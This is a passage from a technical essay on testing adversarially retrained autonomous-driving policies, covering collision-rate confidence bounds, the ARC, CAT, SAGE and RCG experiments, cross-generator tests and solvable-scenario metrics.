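| SMART, imitates recorded driving | 34.0% | 14.3% | 42 |
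| PPO, reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 4.0% | 5 |
| PDM with PPO as a fallback | 76.7% | 0.8% | 1 |

IDM collides less than half as often as PPO, but it reaches its goal in only 15% of scenarios and has about twice as many collisions per goal reached. The combined planner has the fewest collisions and reaches its goal more often than IDM, PDM and SMART. PPO reaches its goal in 3.5 percentage points more scenarios than the combined planner, but with five times as many collisions.

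A single combined score would hide these positions. For example, Sisask and colleagues tested two policies in CARLA that had driving scores of 30 and 29. The first completed 56% of its routes on average, while the second completed 84% and hit other vehicles less often.

### How much zero collisions can prove

The margin of error used for MAD-ARL's non-zero rates shrinks to nothing when there are no collisions, which would wrongly suggest certainty. A different calculation gives an upper limit. If a policy's true collision rate is π, the chance of n independent episodes without a collision is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

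π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. The rule of three, 3/n, approximates the formula well for larger samples, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

For 20,000 episodes, both versions give about 0.015%, or one collision in roughly 6,700 episodes. This assumes exactly zero collisions, but the paper rounds its rates to two decimals, so 0.00 could also mean 99 collisions. Doreste and colleagues write that the two cars never collide, so the count is probably zero, but reporting it would have removed the doubt.

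The limit on the collision rate applies only to the test conditions. The trained adversary always makes the same choice in the same situation, so the episodes differed only in the cars' starting positions, lanes and speeds. Twenty thousand episodes cover that range very well, but they put no limit on that rate with a different adversary, a third car, or a leader that can stop.

For a claim about the retraining method, n is the number of retraining runs, here 10. The formula gives 26%, so ten clean runs are compatible with a method that produces a faulty policy about one time in four. The rule of three would give 30%, but it is too rough for so small a sample. Pooling the 200,000 test episodes does not help, because each policy's 20,000 episodes are all affected by whatever flaws its training left.

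The first stage of the same experiment shows that the concern is realistic. In the order of the paper's table, the first seven naïve policies had a collision rate of 0.00, so a team that stopped after seven runs would have seen no collisions. The eighth policy had a rate of 0.01 and the tenth 0.09, or about one collision in eleven episodes.

Doreste and colleagues still judged this stage stable, because the standard error of the average across the ten runs was 0.92 percentage points, below their threshold of 5. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this is the wrong measure for this purpose, because an interval around the average shows how well the experimenters know the average but shows little about how much individual policies vary. A developer puts one policy on the road, so the worst of the ten matters. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends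 tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains most individual results.

A few training runs can also agree by luck. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found two tasks in which three runs gave a narrow interval and the next 17 contradicted it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of retraining runs produce a faulty policy, a developer would need 59 runs in a row without one.

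All ten retraining runs also started from the same policy, the best of the naïve ones, and used the same adversary. The 26% limit therefore covers only the randomness of retraining that policy against that adversary. A broader test would retrain several naïve policies, including the faulty ones, each against a separately trained adversary. It could use far fewer than 20,000 episodes per policy and still reveal more about the method.

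## New adversaries after retraining: the ARC experiment

In MAD-ARL and in the highway experiment, the retrained cars faced the same adversary in the final test as in retraining. In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) trained new adversaries against each policy after retraining it. Their best retrained policy had about a tenth as many collisions as the naïve policy, while another had three times as many.

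### Following a car that wants to be hit

The ego vehicle follows another car along a highway. Its policy is a small neural network with three inputs (its own speed, the difference in speed between the two cars and the time headway) and one output, which controls the gas and brake. It learned by imitating the default driver in the IPG CarMaker simulator, and that driver aims for a headway of two seconds. This is the imitation policy that sped up to close any gap longer than that, even when the car ahead was slowing down.

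The adversary drives the lead car and gets more reward as the headway shrinks, as in the same team's earlier study. Its speed must stay between 12 and 30 m/s and its acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s². Kuutti and colleagues set these limits so that the follower could avoid every collision, which makes any crash the follower's mistake.

A rough calculation supports them. On the slipperiest road in the experiment, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car can brake at about 3.92 m/s² at most. Suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the leader brakes at 6 m/s² down to its minimum of 12 m/s. If the follower brakes at the same moment, the gap shrinks by

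(18²/2) × (1/3.92 − 1/6) ≈ 14 metres

A two-second gap at that speed is 60 metres. Each second of delay uses up another 18 metres, so the follower could react two seconds late and still avoid contact.

### One loss for both cars

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss. For one step of driving, the adversary's loss is

L = −log π(a|s) × A(s, a) − βH

Here π(a|s) is the probability the adversary assigned to the acceleration it chose, and A, the advantage, is how much better the result was than the average result from that situation. Reducing the loss makes accelerations with better-than-average results more likely. H measures how random the adversary's choices are, and its small weight β keeps the adversary trying different accelerations.

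In ARC, the driving policy (the follower) is trained to increase the loss that the adversary is trained to reduce. The adversary receives the follower's pedal command as an extra input, so the loss also depends on the follower's network, and the training program can calculate which changes to that network would raise it. The follower therefore needs no reward of its own, but nothing in its training favours keeping up with traffic, so it can defeat the adversary by staying far away.

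Kuutti and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the naïve policy. The follower's own loss is

L(follower) = −L + λ × |a(retrained) − a(naïve)|

In every situation during retraining, the program computes the pedal command the naïve policy would have given and penalises the difference between that and the retrained policy's command, with a weight λ of 50,000.

The researchers also wanted to prevent overfitting, in which a policy learns little beyond the habits of one opponent. They ran several simulations in parallel, each with its own adversary. The adversaries learned independently, while experience from all the simulations trained a single driving policy. The researchers tried 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 of these co-trained adversaries, always with 2,500 retraining episodes in total. For comparison, they retrained two more policies against a single adversary that had stopped learning,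 one with the penalty and one without.

### Most of the gain came from having many adversaries

Kuutti and colleagues tested each finished policy in two ways. In the ordinary test, the policy followed a lead car through typical highway scenarios. In the adversarial test, they trained five new adversaries against the policy for 2,500 episodes each and counted the collisions during training. Each episode ended after five minutes or when a collision occurred. The last two columns are averages over the five adversaries.

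| Policy | Mean headway, ordinary driving | Collisions, ordinary driving | Collisions with a new adversary | Episodes until the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naïve | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 | 245 |
| fixed adversary, no penalty | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 | none occurred |
| fixed adversary | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 | 3 |
| 1 co-trained adversary | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 | 16 |
| 5 co-trained adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 456 | 538 |
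| 10 co-trained adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 224 | 532 |
| 25 co-trained adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 | 1,146 |
| 50 co-trained adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 | 775 |

The only policy with no collisions kept an average of 585 metres behind the car in front, compared with 57 metres for the naïve policy. Like the highway car that drove at minimum speed, it avoided the adversary by giving up much of the task. On a busy road, other drivers would move into a gap that long, but the experiment has no other drivers.

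With the penalty, the policy retrained against the fixed adversary stayed closer and crashed in almost every episode, which Kuutti and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They do not report how often the policy hit the adversary it had trained with, so readers cannot tell how misleading that easier test was.

The same policy crashed 55 times in ordinary driving, although the penalty was meant to preserve ordinary driving. This is probably because the penalty applies only to situations that occur during retraining, and a single unchanging adversary produces few of them. In other situations, the network's behaviour could drift without being penalised. When the adversary could learn too, the ordinary collisions disappeared. But the policy with one co-trained adversary had 44% more collisions with new adversaries than the naïve policy had, so by this measure retraining had made it worse.

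Among the policies retrained with the penalty, only those retrained against five or more adversaries had fewer collisions than the naïve policy. The best had 78 collisions, compared with 800 for the naïve policy, which is the 90.25% reduction that Kuutti and colleagues report. The count rose again with 50 adversaries, possibly because each adversary then had only about 50 of the 2,500 episodes.

The 90.25% figure is probably somewhat too favorable, because it comes from the best of five settings, which the researchers chose using the same test that produced the figure. Each average also covers five runs in which different adversaries attacked the same policy, so the averages show little about how a second policy, retrained in the same way, would have performed.

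The evidence that ordinary driving did not suffer is good but limited. The naïve policy's figures match those from the ten-hour test in the earlier study, so each policy probably drove for ten hours here too, or roughly 1,000 km. Zero collisions in ten hours are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 per hour, about one every 350 km. Ten hours is enough to identify a policy that crashes five times an hour, but not to show that two competent policies are equally safe. The headways are more informative, because the naïve policy and the one with 25 adversaries had the same mean headway and the same minimum, 1.74 seconds, so they probably drove similarly.

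### Why a new adversary is a stronger test

An adversary learns to exploit the timing of one particular policy. In the earlier study by Kuutti and colleagues, for example, the adversaries braked just after the follower had sped up. If retraining makes the follower accelerate a little later, the old adversary may brake at the wrong moment and cause no collision, even though braking one second later might still cause a crash. The old adversary is frozen and cannot adjust its timing, but a new one trained against the retrained follower can learn to brake later.

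*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) measured this effect in ships. A trained adversary caused a collision in 68% of runs against one collision-avoidance system and in 19% against a modified version. After another 10 million training steps, the adversary caused collisions in 55% of runs against either version. The modified system was therefore no safer once the adversary had time to adapt, and the apparent gain arose because the adversary was at first unfamiliar with the change.

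Gleave and colleagues had already shown the same thing for retraining in their robot games, where the fine-tuned victim beat the old adversary but lost to a new one. The new adversary also beat the victim from before fine-tuning, so the second weakness had probably been there from the start, and the first adversary could win without exploiting it. A tester can check for this with little extra work by also running each new adversary against the naïve policy. Retraining left an old weakness in place if both policies fail, and may have created a new one if only the retrained policy fails.

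The amount of a gain that survives new adversaries varies. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on policies that play the strategy game StarCraft II. On one map, an undefended policy won 4% of its games under attack, while a policy defended with PATROL, a method of adversarial retraining, won 82%. When the researchers retrained the attackers and changed their density, the defended policy won 38%. It had lost more than half of its gain but still won far more often than the undefended policy had. Because the researchers made both changes together, the result does not show how much each contributed to the drop.

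On another map, simple retraining against fixed attackers raised the win rate under attack from 0 to 80% but lowered the win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. The ARC policy that crashed 55 times showed the same kind of forgetting. Peng and colleagues also attacked cars in HighwayEnv, reducing the win rate of a group of three from 100% to 12%, but they did not repeat the attack on retrained cars there.

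### What the collision counts mix together

The ARC counts come from adversaries that were still learning, so a low count can mean either that the policy is hard to defeat or that the adversary took a long time to learn to defeat it.

Suppose two policies each have 100 collisions in 2,500 episodes. Against the first policy, the adversary causes about one collision every 25 episodes and never improves. Against the second, it causes none for 2,400 episodes, then finds a flaw and causes a collision in each of the last 100. Despite the equal count, the second policy has no defence against the fully trained adversary.

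Part of ARC's reduction is of this kind. With the naïve policy, the first collision came after an average of 245 episodes, which left 2,255 episodes for the other 799 collisions. With the policy retrained against 25 adversaries, it came after an average of 1,146, which left 1,354. Dividing the average collision counts by the episodes left gives collision rates of about 35% and 6%, a reduction of 84% instead of 90%, which is still a large gain. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over five runs, and it cannot show what would have happened after episode 2,500. If the adversaries were still improving at that point, a longer search would have given a smaller reduction.

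A tester can fix this by freezing each new adversary when its training ends and counting collisions in separate test episodes, as Doreste and colleagues did in the highway experiment. The tester can repeat the count after, say, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 training episodes. If the collision rate is still rising at the last count, the adversary's training was too short to support a conclusion.

### A failed attack may be a weak attack

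Training an adversary can prove that a policy has a weakness but not that it has none. Gleave and colleagues describe their attack as a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is, because a better adversary might always do more damage. They trained each adversary from five random starting points and reported the strongest, whereas Kuutti and colleagues report the average of five in their table. The strongest adversary matters more for a safety claim, because an average can look reassuring when four adversaries fail and one succeeds.

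Five searches can also miss a flaw. Kuutti and colleagues found in their earlier study that each adversary tends to settle on one way of causing collisions, and that this way can differ greatly from one run to the next. If each adversary has a 45% chance of finding a particular flaw, there is still a 5% chance that all five miss it.

The range of speeds allowed for the lead car also matters. ARC used 12 to 30 m/s because the naïve policy had crashed most often in that range, out of the four tested in the earlier study. After retraining, a policy might crash most often in a different range. The earlier study's reinforcement learning policy had no collisions between 12 and 30 m/s, but it had a few in both of the ranges that extended to 35 m/s. An attack repeated after retraining should therefore cover all four ranges, including those where the naïve policy did well.

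The choice of learning algorithm also matters. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving software, tried three reinforcement learning algorithms for its adversary, and DQN consistently gave the strongest results. The number of adversarial cars can matter as much. In *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021), a single adversarial car found no weakness in one of four driving policies, and teams of two or three had much higher success rates than single cars. ARC's tests used one adversarial car at a time, always in front, so they don't show how the best policy would cope with a car cutting in from the next lane.

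A stronger attack is informative only if the policy can still avoid a crash. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly because even the best possible driving policy may be exploitable. An unrestricted car can ram anyone, so giving the new adversary more freedom than the old one had may make a real improvement look like a failure. The physical limits should therefore stay the same while the training budget grows.

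### Effort as a metric

The time an adversary needs to find a failure can serve as a separate metric. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed counting the training episodes until the adversary stops improving. They compared two cars in a racing simulator, one with a learned policy and one with a conventional controller that plans ahead using a model of the car. The adversary stopped improving after about 890 episodes against the learned policy and 470 against the controller. Once trained, it took 51 seconds to hit the car with the learned policy and 22 seconds to hit the car with the controller.

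By both measures, the learned policy was harder to defeat. But the adversary eventually earned more reward against it (15,400 compared with 13,900), which Behzadan and Munir interpret as weaker robustness. A policy can therefore take longer to defeat and still perform worse in the end. The ARC results show a smaller discrepancy of this kind. The policies retrained against 5 and 10 adversaries lasted almost the same number of episodes (538 and 532), but the one retrained against 5 then had twice as many collisions.

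Behzadan and Munir insist on using the same network and settings for every adversary in a comparison, and on repeating the runs because learning speed varies by chance. Both rules are easy to follow in a before-and-after test. Even then, the effort an adversary needs to find a flaw measures how hard that flaw is for one learning algorithm to find, and ordinary drivers may trigger a hard-to-find flaw often or never. Kuutti and colleagues add that Behzadan and Munir's adversary had no limits on its behaviour and sometimes drove into the other car from behind at high speed. How quickly it learned to do that is little evidence of how well the other car drives.

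Search effort is most useful as a supplement to the collision rate against finished adversaries. If retraining lowers that rate and also makes the search several times longer, as with ARC's 25 adversaries, the two results support each other. If the search gets longer but the collision rate doesn't fall, the policy still has the flaw.

### Re-attacks in recent driving studies

Some recent studies still test a retrained policy without training new adversaries against it. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained adversarial cars in HighwayEnv and then trained a more robust ego policy against them. In 100 test runs, this policy collected more reward and lasted longer than the earlier one. The test road had three lanes instead of the four used in training, but the researchers did not train new adversaries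 against the robust policy. ARC's policy trained with a fixed adversary shows that success against familiar opponents can be weak evidence of safety against new ones.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* trains the driving policy against an adversary that keeps adapting to it, on the grounds that a policy's failures occur in rarer situations as it improves, and a fixed adversary cannot find them. This should produce better policies, as it did in ARC, but it does not replace a new attack on the finished policy. ARC's single co-trained adversary also adapted throughout training, and new adversaries still caused more collisions with the resulting policy than with the naïve one.

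## Testing across scenario generators: SAGE and RCG

The new adversaries in the ARC experiment earned the same reward as the old ones and drove the same lead car on the same highway, so a policy that withstands them can still fail against a different kind of attack. A tester can check for this by training policies with different scenario generators and running every policy in scenarios from every generator.

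### From a recording to an attack

In *CAT* (short for closed-loop adversarial training), Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) generate scenarios from real traffic. They imported 500 recorded nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset into the MetaDrive simulator. CAT leaves the first second of each scene as recorded and changes the path of one other car for the remaining eight.

A network that predicts traffic proposes 32 paths for that car, each with a probability. CAT also stores the ego vehicle's last five drives through the scene, and scores each path i against them:

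score(i) = pᵢ × Σⱼ qⱼ × 0.99ᵏ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of path i, qⱼ is the probability that the driving policy produces drive j, and k is the time step at which the two cars would first touch. If they would never touch, the term is zero. At ten steps a second, the factor is 0.90 for a collision after one second and 0.55 for one after six seconds. The score is therefore higher for early collisions on paths that a real driver might take.

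The attacking car follows the highest-scoring path, whatever the ego vehicle does. CAT generates a scene in about three seconds, compared with two and a half minutes for an earlier generator, STRIVE, so it can keep producing new attacks as the policy changes during training.

Zhang and colleagues trained several policies from scratch on 400 of the scenes, rather than retraining a finished policy. One of them, trained without an adversary, serves as the naïve policy and provides the equal-training comparison that MAD-ARL lacked. On the other 100 scenes, with CAT generating the attacks, the naïve policy crashed in 43.3% of episodes and the CAT-trained policy in 28.2%.

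### New roads, familiar attacks

The 100 test scenes were new to both policies, and CAT tailored its attacks to each of them. But the attacks still came from the same predictor and score, and the attacking car still never reacted. In *SEAL*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024) object that researchers often test policies with the generator used in training, and that CAT's adversary often drives straight at the ego vehicle without trying to avoid a crash. A policy that learned to expect this could do well on any road where CAT controls the other car.

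Other generators tend to produce different scenarios. Zhang and colleagues also built a simple rule-based generator, which mixes points from the ego vehicle's route with points from the other car's recorded path and draws a smooth curve through them. The result is usually an aggressive cut-in or a blocked lane.

Nie, Mei and colleagues scored both generators for unnatural driving in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. Against a trained policy, the rule-based adversary had a penalty of 114 for harsh acceleration and turning, compared with 3 for CAT's adversary. CAT's adversary had the higher penalty for excessive turns and spinning on the spot, 8 compared with 2.

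Making the attacks more intense, as *Evaluation as Evolution* did, does not solve the problem, because they still come from one generator.

### The cross-test table

Nie and colleagues ran a cross-test to evaluate their own generator, SAGE. SAGE uses the same prediction network as CAT, but they fine-tuned two copies, one mainly for aggressive paths and the other mainly for realistic ones. Averaging the two networks' parameters with different weights produces attacks that range from mild to severe. During training, the attacks become more aggressive, and their share of episodes rises from 10% to 90%.

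They trained four policies on 300 Waymo scenes and tested them on 70 others. The table shows the collision rate in percent, with the reported spread, for each policy (rows) on each test (columns).

| Policy trained with | CAT scenarios | Rule-based scenarios | SAGE scenarios | Unaltered recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 45.4 ± 5.1 | 46.1 ± 4.6 | 44 ± 6 | 23 ± 2 |
| CAT | 29.8 ± 5.0 | 38.9 ± 4.4 | 37 ± 4 | 18 ± 5 |
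| rule-based generator | 34.8 ± 2.8 | 29.3 ± 4.3 | 33 ± 2 | 13 ± 0 |
| SAGE | 30.7 ± 3.7 | 33.4 ± 3.8 | 31 ± 2 | 16 ± 5 |

To measure a gain, subtract a policy's collision rate from the naïve policy's rate in the same column. The gains for the CAT-trained and rule-trained policies are:

- CAT-trained: 45.4 − 29.8 = 15.6 points in CAT scenarios, and 46.1 − 38.9 = 7.2 points in rule-based ones
- rule-trained: 46.1 − 29.3 = 16.8 points in rule-based scenarios, and 45.4 − 34.8 = 10.6 points in CAT ones

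For the CAT-trained policy, 7.2 points of the gain carried over to rule-based scenarios and 8.4 were specific to CAT. For the rule-trained policy, 10.6 points carried over to CAT scenarios and 6.2 did not. A tester who evaluated the CAT-trained policy only in CAT scenarios would have found a gain more than twice as large as the one in rule-based scenarios.

This split assumes that a point of improvement is equally hard to achieve in both kinds of scenario. Averaging over the two policies removes much of that problem:

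own-generator advantage = mean rate with the other generator − mean rate with the training generator

= (38.9 + 34.8)/2 − (29.8 + 29.3)/2 = 7.3 points

The average gain was 16.2 points when policies were tested with the generator used to train them and 8.9 points, about 55% as much, with the other generator. Each average includes each policy and each generator once, so overall differences in driving skill and scenario difficulty cancel out in the comparison.

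The SAGE-trained policy gained 14.7 points in CAT scenarios, 12.7 in rule-based ones and 13 in SAGE ones, so it had no clear advantage in scenarios from the generator it trained with. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of intensities in its training. That is plausible, but SAGE's attacks were also more realistic, which could explain the same results. The shared prediction network is probably not the main reason, because the CAT-trained policy gained only 7 points in SAGE scenarios.

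### Which differences are larger than the spread

The importance of a five-point difference depends on how many training runs each average covers. If the spreads s₁ and s₂ are standard deviations over n runs of each method, the 95% margin on the difference is

t × √[ (s₁² + s₂²)/n ]

where t allows for the small number of runs. It is 2.31 for five runs of each method and 2.78 for three.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Margin with 5 runs | Margin with 3 runs |
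|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-trained against naïve, CAT scenarios | 15.6 | 7.4 | 11.4 |
| rule-trained against naïve, rule-based scenarios | 16.8 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| rule-trained against naïve, CAT scenarios | 10.6 | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| CAT-trained against naïve, rule-based scenarios | 7.2 | 6.6 | 10.2 |
| rule-trained against CAT-trained, rule-based scenarios | 9.6 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| CAT-trained against rule-trained, CAT scenarios | 5.0 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
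| SAGE-trained against CAT-trained, rule-based scenarios | 5.5 | 6.0 | 9.3 |

The gains with the training generator are clear with either three or five runs, as is the part of the rule-trained policy's gain that carried over. The CAT-trained policy's gain in rule-based scenarios is barely above its margin with five runs and below it with three. The SAGE-trained policy is clearly better than the naïve one, by 14.7 and 12.7 points, but the data do not show that it is better than the other two adversarially trained policies.

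The own-generator advantage is easier to detect in the pooled figure than in either column. The pooled advantage is 7.3 points, with a margin of error of about 4.0 points with five runs and 5.6 with three. These margins don't account for the choice of test scenes, however, and with 70 scenes a five-point difference is only three or four scenes.

Other experiments found a smaller advantage or none. In the original study by Zhang and colleagues, the rule-trained policy crashed in 30.3% of CAT scenarios, only 2.2 points more than the CAT-trained one. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports a larger cross-test, with six learning algorithms and five runs of each. Policies trained by these two methods had an average crash rate of 29.6% with their own generator and 28.6% with the other's. A tester therefore can't correct a single-generator result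 by subtracting a standard amount, and has to run the second generator.

### Less driving and more road departures

The rule-trained policy's collision rate was low partly because it drove less. It covered 57% of the route in CAT scenarios and 56% in rule-based ones, compared with 67% and 64% for the naïve policy. The CAT-trained policy covered about as much as the naïve one (66% and 63%), and the SAGE-trained policy covered slightly more (68% and 66%).

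The same trade-off appears in the unaltered recordings. The rule-trained policy had the fewest collisions, 13% compared with 23% for the naïve policy, but its average speed was a third lower and its route completion was 63% rather than 72%. The CAT-trained policy drove a fifth more slowly than the naïve policy and completed 67%. Only the SAGE-trained policy had fewer collisions (16%) than the naïve policy while also completing more of the route (77%) and driving slightly faster.

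These recordings are the closest the experiment comes to ordinary traffic, but they aren't a representative sample of it, because Zhang and colleagues chose the original 500 scenes for their complex interactions. The recorded cars also can't react, so one may hit a slow ego vehicle from behind where a real driver would have braked.

Nie and colleagues also report a cost, which adds 1 for each crash and 1 for each time the car leaves the road. In SAGE scenarios, the average cost per episode was 0.68 for the naïve policy, 0.70 for the CAT-trained one, 0.72 for the rule-trained one and 0.61 for the SAGE-trained one. CAT and rule-based training reduced collisions by 7 and 11 percentage points but didn't reduce the total number of failures, most likely because the cars left the road more often. The reward in CAT's setup discourages this, deducting 10 for leaving the road and only 1 for hitting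 a vehicle, so many of these departures may have been swerves that went too far.

### RCG: six policies and seven tests

*RCG* (Stoler, Yang et al., 2025) counts crashes and road departures separately. Averaged over all its tests, CAT training reduced crashes from 39.0% to 28.5% of episodes but raised road departures from 24.9% to 34.7%, so the success rate hardly changed, rising from 36.1% to 36.8%. A tester who counted only crashes would have reported a reduction of more than a quarter and missed the increase in road departures.

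RCG (real-world crash grounding) changes how a generator chooses among the 32 predicted paths. Stoler and colleagues extracted the movements of 385 road users from surveillance videos of 144 crash scenes. They trained a network on these movements and a much larger set of Waymo recordings to place similar driving behaviour close together and separate safe from unsafe behaviour. RCG keeps the six paths that come nearest to the ego vehicle's earlier drives and selects the one that most resembles known unsafe behaviour.

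The researchers added this method to CAT and to SEAL, whose adversary first follows a chosen path and then reacts to the ego vehicle. They also tested GOOSE, which trains its adversary by reinforcement learning. Each training method used 400 scenes and four training runs. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended without a crash or a road departure. The "Normal" and "Hard" columns use unaltered recordings, and the other five use altered versions of the Normal scenes.

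| Policy trained with | Normal | Hard | GOOSE | CAT | SEAL | CAT-RCG | SEAL-RCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 49.8 | 29.0 | 41.0 | 31.5 | 31.2 | 35.8 | 34.8 |
| GOOSE | 43.5 | 23.0 | 36.3 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| CAT | 50.5 | 29.5 | 36.8 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| SEAL | 54.5 | 36.5 | 39.2 | 34.0 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 41.0 |
| CAT-RCG | 52.2 | 33.2 | 41.2 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
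| SEAL-RCG | 55.5 | 36.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 38.2 | 43.8 | 41.8 |

The pattern from the SAGE cross-test does not recur. Only the SEAL-RCG policy does best in its own generator's scenarios, and it is first or joint first in six of the seven columns. The GOOSE-trained policy has the lowest success rate in GOOSE scenarios. Averaged over the five generators, policies succeeded in 37.7% of scenarios from their own generator and 36.6% of those from the others. This 1.1-point advantage is small compared with the spread between training runs, which is 2 to 8 points in these columns.

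The two experiments measure different things, which may explain some of the contrast. A policy might collide less often when tested against the generator it was trained on, but have no higher success rate because it left the road more often. RCG's breakdown by type of failure combines all seven tests, so we can't tell from it whether this happened. The generators in the RCG experiment are also more alike. CAT, SEAL and the two RCG versions all select from the same 32 paths, whereas the rule-based generator in the SAGE experiment works differently.

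Stoler and colleagues report that RCG improves success by an average of 9.2% relative to policies trained with plain CAT or SEAL. The gains are 3.6 percentage points over CAT and 3.0 over SEAL. For a before-and-after test, the comparison with a policy trained without an adversary matters more. Average success rises from 36.1% for that policy to 40.4% with CAT-RCG and 42.8% with SEAL-RCG.

### Hazards that no generator made

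The Hard column consists of 100 recorded scenes that an earlier screening method flagged as hazardous, using measures such as time to collision, headway and unusual paths. No generator altered these scenes, so a policy should gain very little from having learned a generator's patterns. The scenes are also closer to the hazards that people create, although nearly all the recorded drivers got through them safely.

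Training with CAT made almost no difference here, with 29.5% success compared with 29.0% for the naïve policy. SEAL and SEAL-RCG both reached 36.5%, a gain of 7.5 points. With four runs of each method, SEAL's wider spread gives it a margin of about 14 points, compared with 7.2 for SEAL-RCG. Only the SEAL-RCG gain is larger than its margin, by 0.3 points. It is also the best result of five training methods, so it needs repeating on new scenes.

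All these policies drove poorly. When Stoler and colleagues replayed the human driver's recorded path, it succeeded in 100% of the Normal scenes and 97% of the Hard ones, while the best trained policy succeeded in 55.5% and 36.5%. Training that helps policies this weak may do little for one that already handles the Normal scenes.

### Adv-BMT and the missing columns

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used only one generator for the adversarial test in *Adv-BMT*. Their program first chooses the time and angle of a collision, and a network then works backwards to find a path the adversary could have taken to reach it. They trained each policy eight times and tested it on 100 unaltered recordings and on Adv-BMT's attacks in the same scenes.

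When the attacks for training were prepared in advance, the Adv-BMT-trained policy collided in 25% of Adv-BMT scenarios. Policies trained with CAT, STRIVE and SEAL collided in 29% to 31%, and one trained only on recordings collided in 30%. The lower rate could reflect better driving or familiarity with Adv-BMT, and results from Adv-BMT scenarios alone can't show which. On the unaltered recordings, the Adv-BMT-trained policy collided in 11%, compared with 12% to 14% for the others. This is some support for better driving, but the differences are small.

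Liu and colleagues then let Adv-BMT and CAT adapt their attacks to the policy during training. The CAT-trained policy collided in 22% of Adv-BMT scenarios, the same rate as the Adv-BMT-trained policy, even though it had not trained on Adv-BMT attacks. Testing both policies in CAT scenarios too would have shown whether the Adv-BMT-trained policy could match the CAT-trained one there.

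## Collisions that could have been avoided: solvable scenarios and assigned responsibility

A scenario is solvable if some driving policy could complete the route without a collision. Adding a second generator does not help if the attacks from both are unsolvable for the ego vehicle. A car that swerves into the lane half a second before impact will hit almost any driver, and MAD-ARL's ramming adversary may have caused some such collisions.

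Suppose that a tester runs both policies in the same 100 adversarial scenarios, 30 of which are unsolvable. The naïve policy collides in 50 scenarios and the retrained policy in 40, so the collision rate has fallen by a fifth. But both policies crashed in all 30 unsolvable scenarios, whatever they did. The avoidable-collision rate leaves those out:

avoidable-collision rate = collisions in solvable scenarios / number of solvable scenarios

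- naïve: 20/70 = 28.6%
- retrained: 10/70 = 14.3%

Retraining halved the collisions that better driving could have prevented, but including the unsolvable scenarios makes this gain look like chance. By the margin formula used for MAD-ARL, the collision rate fell by 10 ± 13.7 percentage points across all 100 scenarios, which is within the margin of error. Across the 70 solvable scenarios, it fell by 14.3 ± 13.4 points, slightly more than the margin.

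The raw collision rate can also favor an extremely cautious policy. A policy that drives very slowly may never reach the place where the attack happens, so it can avoid a collision in scenarios that are unsolvable for a car that covers its route. If it crashed in 10 solvable scenarios and 5 unsolvable ones, its raw collision rate would be 15%, far below the retrained policy's 40%, even though it handled the solvable scenarios no better.

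*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the raw collision rate depends on the adversary's limits. The study estimated the "largest feasible region", the set of situations from which some driving policy could still avoid a collision, and trained an adversary to keep the ego vehicle inside it. At the intersections of one simulated town, the same driving policy collided in 37.5% of episodes with an unrestricted adversary and in 5.0% with the restricted one. A tester who introduced such a limit between the tests before and after retraining would see collisions fall by 87% even if the policy had not changed.

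### An adversary that loses reward for crashing

Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024), in *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, instead penalised the adversary for collisions. The adversary drove in front of the ego vehicle and earned the most reward when the gap was 0.25 metres. They reasoned that if the ego vehicle is safer, the adversary can drive more aggressively with the same outcome, so they measured how hard the adversary braked.

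Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of the IDM car-following formula, with minimum gaps of 10 and 20 metres, and trained three adversaries against each. At the same distance, the adversaries braked harder in front of the 20-metre version. This comparison excluded situations with a time to collision below 0.2 seconds, which Zhu and colleagues considered unavoidable. None of the six adversaries caused a collision in 200 test scenarios. The braking measure ranked the two versions as expected, but the safer one simply stayed further back, so a tester would still need to measure progress.

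### Training on attacks that an expert can survive

A policy learns almost nothing from unsolvable scenarios, since every action ends in a large penalty. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, argue that such scenarios also make policies overcautious. In a related result, University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that training data that made better use of near misses alongside crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% on its test track.

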